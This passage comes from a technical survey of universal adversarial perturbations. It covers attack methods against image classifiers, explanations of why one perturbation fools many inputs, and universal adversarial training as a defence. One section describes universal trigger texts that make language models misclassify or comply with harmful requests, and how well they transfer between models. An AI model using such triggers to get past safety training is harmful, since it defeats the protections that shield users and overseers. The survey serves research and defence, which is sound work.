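where ℓᵢ(δ) is the output of layer i and K is the number of layers used. Minimising this makes the activations in every one of those layers as large as the budget allows. When the attacker later adds δ to a real image, the network's filters respond to patterns that have nothing to do with the image's content. Each layer passes the distortion on to the next, and by the end it is often enough to change the label.

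A perturbation optimised without an image has entries between −10 and 10, while real pixels range from 0 to 255, so it may be too weak to have much effect when added to an image. Mopuri and colleagues raised fooling ratios by about 10 percentage points by adding random noise with the mean and range of real images during the search. With this noise and a budget of 10, the average fooling ratio was 69.2% on the network under attack and 45.1% on other networks. Random perturbations of the same size fooled the networks on 8% to 13% of images. The weakest result was 37.3%, on ResNet-152, and using real training images instead of noise raised it to 66.7%. The method still used some data, as Mopuri and colleagues decided when to stop the search using 1,000 images from an unrelated dataset.

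Because the loss involves no labels, it also works on networks that do not classify whole images. One such network labels every pixel and is scored by the average overlap between its predicted regions and the correct ones. The perturbation lowered its score from 46.2 on clean images to 10.4.

*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* replaces the noise with pieces of the perturbation itself. Networks often recognise different objects in different parts of a universal perturbation. In one example, the network classified the whole pattern as a safe, but cropped regions as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine. The method adds noise to the unfinished perturbation, crops and enlarges random regions, and uses these crops as the images to attack. It also rotates, scales or shuffles the crops and gives more weight to those the current perturbation affects least.

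This reached an average fooling ratio of 90.0% on the five standard networks in white-box attacks. A perturbation computed on ResNet-152 averaged 79.3% over the five, compared with 65.8% for an earlier data-free method and 74.1% for Liu and colleagues' method, which used ImageNet images. The method that used images was still better against ResNet-152 itself, so the data-free perturbation's higher average came from transfer to the other networks. With GoogLeNet as the source, the data-free perturbation averaged 72.4%, below the 75.9% for the method that used images. A lack of training data is evidently no longer much of an obstacle for an attacker who has the weights of a similar network.

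### Generator networks and evolutionary search

An attacker can train a second network to produce δ instead of optimising it directly. Hayes and Danezis did this in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) with a generator that turns a random vector into a perturbation, which they scale to fit the budget and add to training images. The target network's weights stay fixed, and the gradient of its loss passes back through it to update the generator.

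A trained generator can produce many perturbations. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), changing the generator's random input pattern gives a different universal perturbation. The generator in *NAG* (2017) is meant to cover the whole range of perturbations that work on a given classifier. Its loss has one term that rewards fooling the classifier and another that rewards perturbations with different effects on the classifier's internal features. Without the second term, the generator could achieve a low loss by producing the same perturbation for every input.

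*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) also includes generators that take the image as input among universal attacks, since one trained generator serves every image. Under Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' definition, these generators are per-input attacks, because each image gets its own perturbation.

Generators outperform the original algorithm on some networks, but not the better direct methods, although *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) credits them with higher fooling rates, better transfer and smaller perturbations. In the figures that Zhang, Benz and colleagues collected, the generator NAG reached 90.4% on GoogLeNet, about 11 points above the original algorithm. On VGG-16 it reached 77.6%, slightly below the original algorithm, while a direct gradient method reached 97.4%. Direct methods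 also don't require training a generator.

All of these methods need gradients from the target network or a substitute, but an evolutionary search needs only a network's outputs. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses such a search. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations, scores each by how many errors it causes, combines the better ones at random and alters some of their pixels. Candidates that exceed a size limit lose points, and the limit tightens as the search proceeds. After 64 rounds, accuracy had fallen from 69.8% to 40.6% on GoogLeNet, from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50 and from 81.1% to 58.2% on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The limit applies to the perturbation's overall size rather than to each pixel, so these results are not comparable with those at a per-pixel budget of 10/255.

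### Trigger texts for language models

Language models have a counterpart to the universal perturbation. In 2019 Wallace and colleagues showed that adding a short, usually nonsensical piece of text, called a trigger, to many different inputs can make a model fail on them. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so the limit is on the trigger's length, and a reader can see the trigger. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) confirms the effect on a model that judges whether reviews are positive or negative. A trigger of five tokens (words or parts of words) cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and a ten-token trigger cut it to 0.4%.

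It is less clear whether a trigger found on one model works on another. The 2023 paper reports easy transfer in some cases, and other work from that year suggested that triggers which make chatbots comply with harmful requests transfer widely. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested this on 13 open models by measuring how much a trigger raised the share of harmful responses. On three of the 13, there was no average increase from triggers computed on groups of models whose triggers had transferred well in the earlier work. Transfer was unreliable even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

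How well triggers worked depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Models trained for safety on human preferences resisted triggers computed on other models, and often those computed on them directly. Triggers computed on the larger Llama 2 model raised its share of harmful responses by only 4 percentage points on average. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example responses were much easier to attack, and most triggers computed on them also worked on new kinds of harmful request. A trigger can therefore work on many inputs to one model but fail on other models.

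Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier finding that triggers transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Their results show that the search method they tested does not reliably find triggers that transfer widely, though such triggers could still exist. The open models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

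## Why one perturbation works on many inputs

In a linear classifier, a fixed perturbation shifts the scores of every image by the same amounts. In a deep network, its effect varies from image to image, so a shared weakness needs another explanation. The usual explanations of per-input attacks address why each image lies close to a decision boundary, but not why one direction leads across the boundary for most images. A survey by Zhang and colleagues divides the explanations for universal perturbations into those about the shape of the boundary and those about the features that the perturbation contains.

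### Normals in a shared subspace

The smallest perturbation that changes the label of an image x, written r(x), is perpendicular to the decision boundary, making it a normal to the boundary. Its length is the distance from the image to the boundary. If the normals of different images pointed in unrelated directions, no fixed perturbation could do much better than random noise. Random noise needs an ℓ2 norm of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical ImageNet image, roughly √d times the length of r(x), where d is the number of pixel values. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found universal perturbations with a norm of 2,000, so they looked for correlations between the normals.

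They computed r(x) for many validation images on the network CaffeNet, scaled each to length 1, and made these vectors the columns of a matrix:

$$N=\left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2}\;\cdots\;\frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right]$$

The singular values of N measure how much its columns, the normals, spread along a set of perpendicular directions. With a linear classifier for two classes, all normals lie on one line, and only one singular value is above zero. With random columns, the singular values decline slowly. CaffeNet's declined quickly, so most of its normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space.

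A random vector of norm 2,000, drawn from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors, fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for fully random vectors and 85% for the optimised universal perturbation. Knowing the subspace therefore helps an attacker, but the gap between 38% and 85% means that either the choice of direction within it also matters a great deal or some other factor is involved.

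Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned the idea into a theorem. For simplicity, they scale distances so that every image lies at distance 1 from the boundary. They assume that the boundary is roughly flat near each image, and that an m-dimensional subspace contains at least a fraction 1 − ξ of the length of every normal. Then, for any failure rate η, there is a perturbation δ with

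$$\|\delta\|_2\le\frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\eta\,(1-\xi)}$$

such that either adding or subtracting δ changes the label of at least a share 1 − η of the images. The proof picks a random vector of this length from the subspace. For any one image, the vector reaches far enough along the normal with probability at least 1 − η. The average random vector therefore works on at least a share 1 − η of all images, and at least one vector must do as well as the average.

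The bound grows with √m instead of √d, so it is small when m is small. For deep networks, however, m is typically larger than the number of classes. With m = 1,000, ξ = 0 and a failure rate of 20%, the bound is 261 times the distance to the boundary. Random noise in an image of 150,000 values needs a norm of around 390 times that distance. The flat model therefore guarantees only a modest advantage over noise, while the advantage in the experiments was about tenfold.

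### Shared curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that curvature was the missing factor. Suppose an image lies one unit inside the edge of a disc of radius 10, and everything outside the disc belongs to another class. The shortest path out is one unit long, but a path at a right angle to it also reaches the edge, after √19, or about 4.4, units. If the edge were a straight line, that second path would run parallel to it and never cross. They call a boundary that bends around the image in this way positively curved. If the boundary is positively curved along the same direction for many images, a perturbation in that direction can move all of them across, even if their normals have nothing in common.

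The second theorem makes this precise. Let F be the score of the competing class minus the score of the current class, z = x + r(x) the nearest boundary point, and H the matrix of second derivatives of F at z. Let α be the length of the gradient of F at z divided by the length of r(x). The theorem has two assumptions:

- Within the distance ρ defined below, any perturbation that crosses a quadratic approximation of the boundary changes the label.
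- There is an m-dimensional subspace in which most directions have positive curvature of at least κ. For a random unit vector v from the subspace, and almost every image, the following holds with probability at least 1 − β for all vectors u in the plane spanned by r(x) and v:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,u^{\top}H\,u\;\ge\;\kappa\,\|u\|_2^2$$

Then some perturbation changes the label of at least a share 1 − η − β of the images, and its norm is at most

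$$\rho=\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\eta)}{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

Stronger curvature makes smaller universal perturbations possible. With m = 100 and η = 0.1, the bound falls from 34.5 times the distance to the boundary at κ = 0.01 to 5.6 times at κ = 0.1.

To check the second assumption, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, and averaged its second-derivative matrices at the boundary points of 100 training images. The leading eigenvectors of the average span the candidate subspace. When they kept only a few of these eigenvectors, the average curvature on validation images was clearly positive. Random vectors from this subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images, with a fifth of the norm that random noise needs. The original algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace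 of normals did considerably worse.

A subspace of effective directions would also explain why repeated runs of the original algorithm give perturbations at nearly right angles. The subspaces of two different networks partly overlapped, which is consistent with perturbations transferring between networks.

Curvature is an uncertain explanation, partly because many networks use only piecewise-linear units, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. A boundary made of flat facets can still bend around an image over a longer distance, as the disc argument requires, but a derivative at a single point doesn't measure that bending.

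A second problem is that curvature is hard to separate from slope. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) ranked image-space directions by curvature and found that attacks using only first derivatives exploited the same directions. They then replaced the curvature calculation with a singular value decomposition of per-input DeepFool perturbations, which is much like the earlier analysis of normals, and saw the same pattern in classification accuracy. The strongly curved directions may simply be those in which the scores change fastest.

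In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) derived a curvature formula that corrects errors in earlier estimates, and applied it to residual networks. With ordinary training, the boundary near test images tended to have negative mean curvature, whereas the 2017 account might suggest the opposite. Both results can be right. The theorem needs only a small subspace of positive curvature that many images share, and Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point, measured in directions they chose separately for each image. Their result does rule out positive curvature as a general property of the boundary near images.

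Paiton and colleagues also searched for up to 50 perpendicular directions in which each image could be pushed across the decision boundary. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, so each image had many directions in which a small change would cross it. This makes it less surprising that different images share some of these directions, though the experiment did not test for that.

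### Directions that early layers amplify

A decision boundary is defined by the network's final output, but Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the weakness in earlier layers. Their premise is that a perturbation that strongly disturbs an early layer on every image will probably also disturb the later layers and eventually change the label.

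Let fᵢ(x) be the output of layer i, and Jᵢ(x) its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel. For a small perturbation,

$$f_i(x+\delta)-f_i(x)\approx J_i(x)\,\delta$$

The perturbation that disturbs the layer most on one image is therefore the one that maximises the q-norm of Jᵢ(x)δ among all δ with a fixed p-norm. Mathematicians call the solution a (p, q)-singular vector. To make it universal, Khrulkov and Oseledets add up the disturbance over a batch of images:

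$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p=\varepsilon}\;\sum_{j}\|J_i(x_j)\,\delta\|_q^q$$

This is the same problem as before for one tall matrix J, made by stacking the Jacobians of all the images. They solve it with a power method, which repeatedly multiplies by J and its transpose. For an ℓ∞ budget, p is infinite and each round reduces to

$$\delta\leftarrow\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(J^{\top}\psi_q(J\delta)\big),\qquad \psi_q(t)=\mathrm{sign}(t)\,|t|^{q-1}$$

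where ψ acts on each entry separately. For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, J would take up about 30 terabytes, but automatic differentiation gives the two products without ever storing the matrix.

With 64 images, q = 10 and a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, the perturbations fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. With only 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56%. The original algorithm took ten times as long on 128 images and reached only about 20%. An amplified direction evidently varies so little from image to image that a handful of images is enough to find it.

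A perturbation computed for one network can also fool others. The perturbation from VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%, more than the perturbations computed for those two networks did. The patterns looked like dense edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested that most networks detect edges in their first layers, so noise made of edges would disrupt them all.

The argument is weakest at the step from a disturbed layer to a wrong label, since the objective doesn't involve labels. In VGG-19, a later layer had a singular value almost four times that of the best early layer, but the perturbation computed from that later layer fooled the network less often, on 52% of images. Gradient methods that work on the final output later fooled VGG-19 on about 95% of images. Amplification in early layers explains a substantial part of the effect, but not all of it.

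This account is closer to the first one than it looks. If the "layer" is the difference between two class scores, each Jacobian is a single gradient gⱼ, which points along the normal when the boundary is flat. With p = q = 2, the objective becomes

$$\sum_j (g_j\cdot\delta)^2=\delta^{\top}\Big(\sum_j g_j g_j^{\top}\Big)\delta$$

and its solution is the leading eigenvector of the matrix in brackets. If the gradients all have length 1, this is also the first singular vector of N. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) uses a matrix of this kind to compute a universal direction for networks that recover messages from noisy transmissions, so the idea of a shared direction is not specific to images.

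### The perturbation as the dominant input

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that a universal perturbation supplies the features that determine the output, and that the image, rather than the perturbation, acts as noise.

Their test uses the logits, the scores for all classes before the network converts them to probabilities. They feed the network the image alone, the perturbation alone, and the sum of the two, which gives three lists of 1,000 logits. Then they compute the Pearson correlation between the logits of the sum and those of each part. A correlation near 1 means that the part largely determines the output, and one near 0 means that it has little effect on it.

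They first checked the measure on VGG-19 by adding together the two images in each of 1,000 pairs of ordinary images. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the label of one of the two images, and 96% of the time this was the image with the higher correlation with the sum. When they instead added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a 0–1 scale to an image, the sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the image and a low correlation with the noise.

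A universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion" gave the opposite result. The logits of the sum correlated strongly with those of the perturbation and had close to zero correlation with those of the image. A universal perturbation without a target label also dominated the image, but less clearly. With per-input perturbations, the image remained the stronger influence even though the network misclassified it, and the perturbation's own logits were only weakly related to the output. Universal perturbations apparently contain features of their own, while per-input perturbations form features only in combination with their images.

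If the image is only background noise, an attacker should be able to compute the perturbation from almost any images. Zhang and colleagues tried three unrelated photo collections and found that they worked about as well as ImageNet. Perturbations computed from photographs of places, for example, made VGG-16 give the chosen label to 73% of ImageNet images, averaged over eight target labels. But plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the background has to somewhat resemble a natural image.

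The features are also largely specific to one network. The "sea lion" perturbations often fooled other networks, but they produced the label "sea lion" on fewer than 2% of images, except when transferred between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19.

The correlation test shows that the perturbation dominates. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) attribute the dominance of such a faint pattern to spatial frequency. Smooth areas of an image have low frequencies, while edges and fine texture have high ones. When they added patterns of different frequencies and strengths to photographs, higher-frequency patterns influenced the output more, and frequency mattered more than strength. Natural images have most of their content at low and middle frequencies, so they have little high-frequency content to interfere with a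 fine pattern.

They then restricted universal perturbations to high frequencies. The restricted perturbations fooled five networks on 78% to 92% of images, compared with 86% to 94% without the restriction. Zhang and colleagues go as far as calling universal perturbations a strictly high-frequency phenomenon, unlike per-input perturbations, which can also work at low frequencies.

In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) traced the perturbation's dominance through the network by measuring the entropy of each layer's activations, which is low when a few neurons account for most of the activity. In the first layers of a ResNet-50, clean and perturbed images had similar entropy. In the deep layers, the entropy of perturbed images was far lower and close to that of the perturbation on its own. Low entropy could be a by-product of a confident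 prediction rather than its cause, but their second experiment is harder to explain that way. They fine-tuned seven networks to classify low-entropy images correctly, without computing any universal perturbations. The average success rate of targeted attacks fell from 79% to 3%, and clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

### Predictive but fragile features

The dominance account does not explain why a network would learn to respond so strongly to such patterns. One answer is that the patterns help it classify ordinary images, so using them is not a mistake. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that images contain "non-robust features", which correlate with the correct label but which a small perturbation can reverse.

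In earlier work, Jetley and colleagues identified the most strongly curved directions for each class and removed everything else from the images. A relatively small number of these directions often preserved most of the accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed little. Some directions also worked as universal perturbations that pushed images towards a single class. For example, adding faint diamond stripes to a picture of a deer, or to almost any other image, made one network classify it as a frog. If the network relies on the same directions to recognise real frogs, it cannot ignore them without losing accuracy.

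Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, tested more directly whether universal perturbations carry such features. They used ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes and built a training set as follows:

1. Pick a random target class for each image.
2. Add a perturbation that makes an existing network predict that class.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class.

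Nearly all the labels now look wrong to a person, and only the perturbations are related to them. If a new network trained on this set classifies unaltered photographs correctly, it must have learned something useful from the perturbations. The new network's accuracy was 74.5% with per-input perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones, where guessing would give 10%. Universal perturbations therefore carry features that generalise, but these are much weaker than the features in per-input perturbations.

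The signal faded as more images had to share a perturbation:

| Images used to compute each perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered photographs | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Sharing a perturbation within a single class hardly helped, with an accuracy of 23.9%. The perturbations also transferred to other networks less well than per-input ones, which further suggests that they depend less on features that all networks learn.

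*Benign Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports a much higher accuracy, 66.3% on the original images, for classifiers trained on universally perturbed CIFAR-10 images with the target labels. Both results are well above chance, but the dataset and procedure differ from those of Park and colleagues, so it is unclear how strong the features in a typical universal perturbation are.

Universal perturbations carry a weaker signal for generalisation than per-input perturbations, but they look more meaningful to people. When Park and colleagues magnified universal perturbations, they could make out bird heads, cat faces and car outlines, and the regions that looked most like the target class were also the most effective on their own. They saw nothing recognisable in per-input perturbations. The shapes became clear only when 64 or more images shared a perturbation, and by then most of the signal for generalisation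 was gone.

### How the explanations fit together

These accounts mostly explain different things. The geometric ones describe where the shared directions are, the singular vectors show how the layers amplify them, the correlation test describes the result at the output, and non-robust features are a possible reason the network learned them. The experiments by Jetley and colleagues connect the geometric accounts to non-robust features. However, the accounts make different predictions in a few places.

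Reversing a perturbation's sign is one way to test whether flat or curved decision boundaries better explain why it works on many inputs. In the flat model, subtracting δ moves an image away from the boundary that adding δ would cross. Similarly, if δ resembles a sea lion to the network, −δ should not. But a boundary that bends around an image can be crossed in both directions. Jetley and colleagues found that the target class's score often rose whichever way they moved along a positively curved direction, which favours the curvature explanation. However, they had selected those directions for their curvature, so a fairer test would reverse perturbations from an ordinary attack.

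Another test is to shift the perturbation sideways. A shifted copy is a different direction in image space, and the two theorems give no reason to expect it to still work. A network that detects a pattern wherever it appears should still respond to it. Results from Park and colleagues favour the feature accounts, because universal perturbations kept some of their effect after shifts of various sizes, while per-input ones fell to chance level when shifted by more than eight pixels.

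Recent work suggests a possible cause that may underlie all of these. Networks can represent more features than a layer has dimensions by giving the features directions that are not perpendicular. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, where activating one feature also partly activates others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that interference is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds, in small models where the amount of superposition can be controlled, that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Correlations in the data shape how the features overlap, which would explain why attacks transfer between models that learn from similar data.

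Both papers are about adversarial examples in general, but their explanation plausibly extends to universal perturbations. The overlaps depend on the weights and not on the image, so one fixed perturbation could cause similar interference in many images. One could test this directly by varying the amount of superposition and measuring how large a universal perturbation has to be to work.

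## Universal adversarial training

If one fixed change can fool an ordinarily trained network on most images, a natural remedy is to include such changes in the training data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this in 2016 on VGG-F, which their attack fooled on 93.7% of images. They computed ten universal perturbations in advance and trained the network for five more passes through the data. Each image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten, picked at random, and otherwise stayed clean. To reduce overfitting, they kept each perturbation's direction but scaled it for each image to the smallest size that fooled the network.

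An attacker can compute a new perturbation for the new weights, and one computed this way fooled the network on 76.2% of the validation images. After another round of training with ten more perturbations, computed for the improved network, the fooling ratio rose to 80.0%. Further rounds brought no improvement over 76.2%.

### Why stored perturbations are not enough

A two-pixel example shows how training on a stored perturbation can fail. Suppose pixel values are measured from mid-grey, every image of class +1 is (3, 1), and every image of class −1 is (−3, −1). The classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the class from its sign. Training minimises the squared difference between the score and the class label, +1 or −1. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 1.5, which is enough to flip the sign of the second pixel but not the first.

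With weights (0.1, 0.7), the clean scores are exactly 1 and −1, but most of each score comes from the fragile second pixel. Adding δ = (1.5, 1.5) raises both scores by 1.2, so images of class −1, which make up half of all images, get a score of 0.2 and the wrong label.

Suppose the defender stores this δ and trains on images both with and without it. The weights (0.5, −0.5) bring the loss to zero on both, because the clean scores are still 1 and −1, and δ changes them by 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. But the classifier is no less sensitive than before, since a new perturbation, (1.5, −1.5), shifts the scores by 1.5 and again fools it on half of the images.

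If images had only two pixels, also storing this second perturbation would solve the problem. But an image for VGG-F has about 150,000 values, so ten stored perturbations leave almost all directions unconstrained, and a network typically has many universal perturbations at nearly right angles to each other. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, reviewed several defences that train on a fixed collection of perturbations or on the output of a generator network. They found these defences helped only slightly, probably because the model overfits to perturbations that do not change as it learns.

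Sun and colleagues found the same weakness in a more recent test. They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by revealing the attacker's target label, and fine-tuned networks on ten perturbations aimed at that label. Clean accuracy did not fall, but accuracy under attack averaged only 47.6% over six networks.

### A game between a classifier and a "conman"

The perturbations therefore have to change along with the weights. Per-input adversarial training does this by attacking the current network at every update, but finding a universal perturbation takes far longer than a per-input attack. If a search takes 20,000 gradient steps and training takes 80,000 weight updates, a new search for each update would need 1.6 billion gradient steps. Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues considered this unfeasible and looked for a method that needs fewer searches in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial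 Perturbations* (2018).

They described training as a game between two players. The classifier chooses weights that make the loss small, and the "conman" chooses one perturbation, added to every training image, that makes the same loss large. To solve the game they adapted fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player repeatedly finds the best response to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. In round n, the classifier f therefore minimises

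$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\mathcal{L}(f,\mathcal{D}_i)$$

where 𝒟₀ is the original dataset and each later 𝒟ᵢ is the dataset with perturbation i added to every image. Storing a perturbed dataset takes little memory, because the defender only has to keep the perturbation. Storing every past classifier would take far more, so Pérolat and colleagues trained a single network as an approximation to the average of the past ones. Each round has two steps:

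1. Train the network for several thousand updates on the clean images and on all the perturbed versions so far.
2. Compute a new universal perturbation for the current network and add it to the collection.

Unlike the 2016 experiment, this method keeps all the old perturbations and runs many rounds. Pérolat and colleagues computed a new perturbation only after every 5,000 to 10,000 weight updates, although Shafahi and colleagues later described the method as computing one after every update. Each search for a perturbation took 10,000 to 20,000 gradient steps on smaller batches. Measured by the number of images processed, the searches added about 80% to the computation needed to train the weights. The training was also long, with the last scheduled drop in the learning rate on CIFAR-10 coming after 450,000 updates.

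They tested each network on the newest perturbation before adding that perturbation to training. On CIFAR-10, with a large budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, no method except fictitious play gave any protection, not even per-input adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy under a perturbation of size 8 almost matched clean accuracy. The method also improved attacked accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 24. In these experiments it reduced clean accuracy less than per-input training did.

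### One perturbation that changes throughout training

Shafahi and colleagues removed the separate search. They wrote universal adversarial training as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)$$

Unlike in per-input adversarial training, the maximum is outside the average, so all N images share one δ. The algorithm keeps a single δ from the start of training to the end and goes through the following steps for each batch B:

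1. Add the current δ to every image in the batch and compute the average gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Combine it with the previous direction, using momentum μ: g ← μg − 𝔼[∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y)].
2. Move the weights a small step, θ ← θ + τg, where τ is the learning rate. This lowers the loss on the perturbed images.
3. With the new weights and the same batch, compute the average gradient with respect to δ and take a sign step the size of the whole budget: δ ← δ + ε sign(𝔼[∇_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)]).
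4. Project δ back into the budget and go on to the next batch.

Per-input training needs an inner loop because a perturbation fitted to one image is of little use for the images in the next batch, and PGD has to start again each time. A universal perturbation is shared by all images, so each batch gives another estimate of the direction that raises the loss on the whole dataset. These estimates accumulate over training, as gradient estimates do for the weights. The weights also change little in one update, so a δ that was effective before the update is usually still effective after it. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) gives the same reason for starting each search from the previous result.

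Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a δ updated in this way could keep up with the changing weights. With an ℓ∞ budget, the large step helps because it lets the whole perturbation reverse in two updates. An entry of δ at +ε stays there as long as each batch gives a positive gradient, drops to 0 after one negative gradient and reaches −ε after a second.

Shafahi and colleagues also tried updating δ with plain gradient steps and with Adam. They compared the update rules by measuring the network's accuracy just before and after each change to δ. Accuracy fell most with full-budget sign steps. The drop was too small to see with plain gradient steps, which also produced a less robust network.

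In the two-pixel example, the algorithm uses a learning rate of 0.05, no momentum and both classes in every batch. The classifier is safe from every universal perturbation within the budget when its clean score for class +1 exceeds the largest possible shift, 1.5(|w₁| + |w₂|).

| | Weights | δ | Clean score for class +1 | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.10, 0.70) | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.00 | 1.20 |
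| After update 1 | (−0.08, 0.52) | (0, 1.5) | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| After update 2 | (0.14, 0.48) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| After update 3 | (0.03, 0.35) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| After update 4 | (0.11, 0.32) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.66 | 0.65 |

At the start, δ shifts both scores by 1.2, so the gradient for each weight is 2 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 3.6 and both weights fall by 0.18. The weight on the first pixel is now negative, as it was earlier when the classifier began to cancel the stored perturbation. This time δ changes too. Its first entry drops from 1.5 to 0, and its second would rise to 3 but is clipped to 1.5.

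In the second update, δ no longer pushes the first weight down, and the poor fit to the clean images raises that weight back to 0.14. The first entry of δ then returns to 1.5. After the fourth update, no universal perturbation within the budget can fool the classifier on either class. The best weights for this min-max problem are about (0.27, 0), so the classifier ends up giving the fragile pixel no weight. With these weights, the clean scores are 0.8 and −0.8, slightly off their targets, and no δ can shift them by more than 0.4.

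### Both gradients from one backward pass

The alternating algorithm needs two forward and backward passes for each weight update, one for the weights and one for δ, so training takes about twice as long as usual. Shafahi and colleagues removed almost all of this extra time with a simultaneous version that computes both gradients in one backward pass and then updates the weights and δ together. They later extended the idea to per-input perturbations in *Adversarial Training for Free!*.

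The two versions differ only in that the simultaneous one computes the gradient for δ with the old weights. The order of updates mattered, especially on ImageNet, although Shafahi and colleagues had expected it to matter little because a universal perturbation depends only weakly on the images in a batch.

### Accuracy under universal attack

On CIFAR-10, they trained wide residual networks for 80,000 updates each at an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. They then attacked each finished network with new universal perturbations, computed with full access to its weights, and reported accuracy under the strongest attack they had.

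| Training method | Passes per weight update | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Per-input, one FGSM step | 2 | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Per-input, seven PGD steps | 8 | 87.25% | 86.1% |
| Universal, alternating, Adam steps for δ | 2 | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| Universal, alternating, sign steps for δ | 2 | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, simultaneous | 1 | 93.5% | 86.1% |

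Universal training gave the highest accuracy under attack, with about a quarter of the computation of PGD training. Its lead comes from higher clean accuracy, since the universal attack lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points and lowered that of the network with universal training and sign steps by 1.7 points. The main benefit of universal training on this dataset is therefore similar protection with less computation.

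ImageNet is a harder test because attacks on it usually use larger perturbations. Shafahi and colleagues allowed changes of up to 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale and noted that no network at the time could withstand per-input attacks of that size. They trained AlexNet with its usual settings.

| AlexNet training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack | Clean, correct label in top five | Attacked, correct label in top five |
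|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% | 79.0% | 9.4% |
| Universal, alternating | 49.5% | 42.0% | 72.7% | 65.8% |
| Universal, simultaneous | 48.4% | 28.3% | 72.4% | 48.3% |

The alternating version lost 6.9 points of clean accuracy and gained 38.1 points under attack. The simultaneous version needed less computation, but on ImageNet it lost slightly more clean accuracy and gained much less under attack. Since the two versions differ only in the weights used for the δ gradient, this supports the concern of Mummadi and colleagues that δ may not keep up with the network. With universal training, a larger network, ResNet-101, classified 74.4% of attacked images correctly, compared with 7.2% for the ordinarily trained version.

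Training also changed what an attack looks like. The regular geometric patterns seen in universal perturbations for ordinary networks were mostly absent from those computed for the hardened networks. Shafahi and colleagues also attacked single CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 30, large enough for the changes to be visible. Attacks on the hardened network often gave an image features of another class that a person could recognise, while many images from attacks on the ordinary network still looked like the originals with noise added.

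### Per-input attacks on the hardened network

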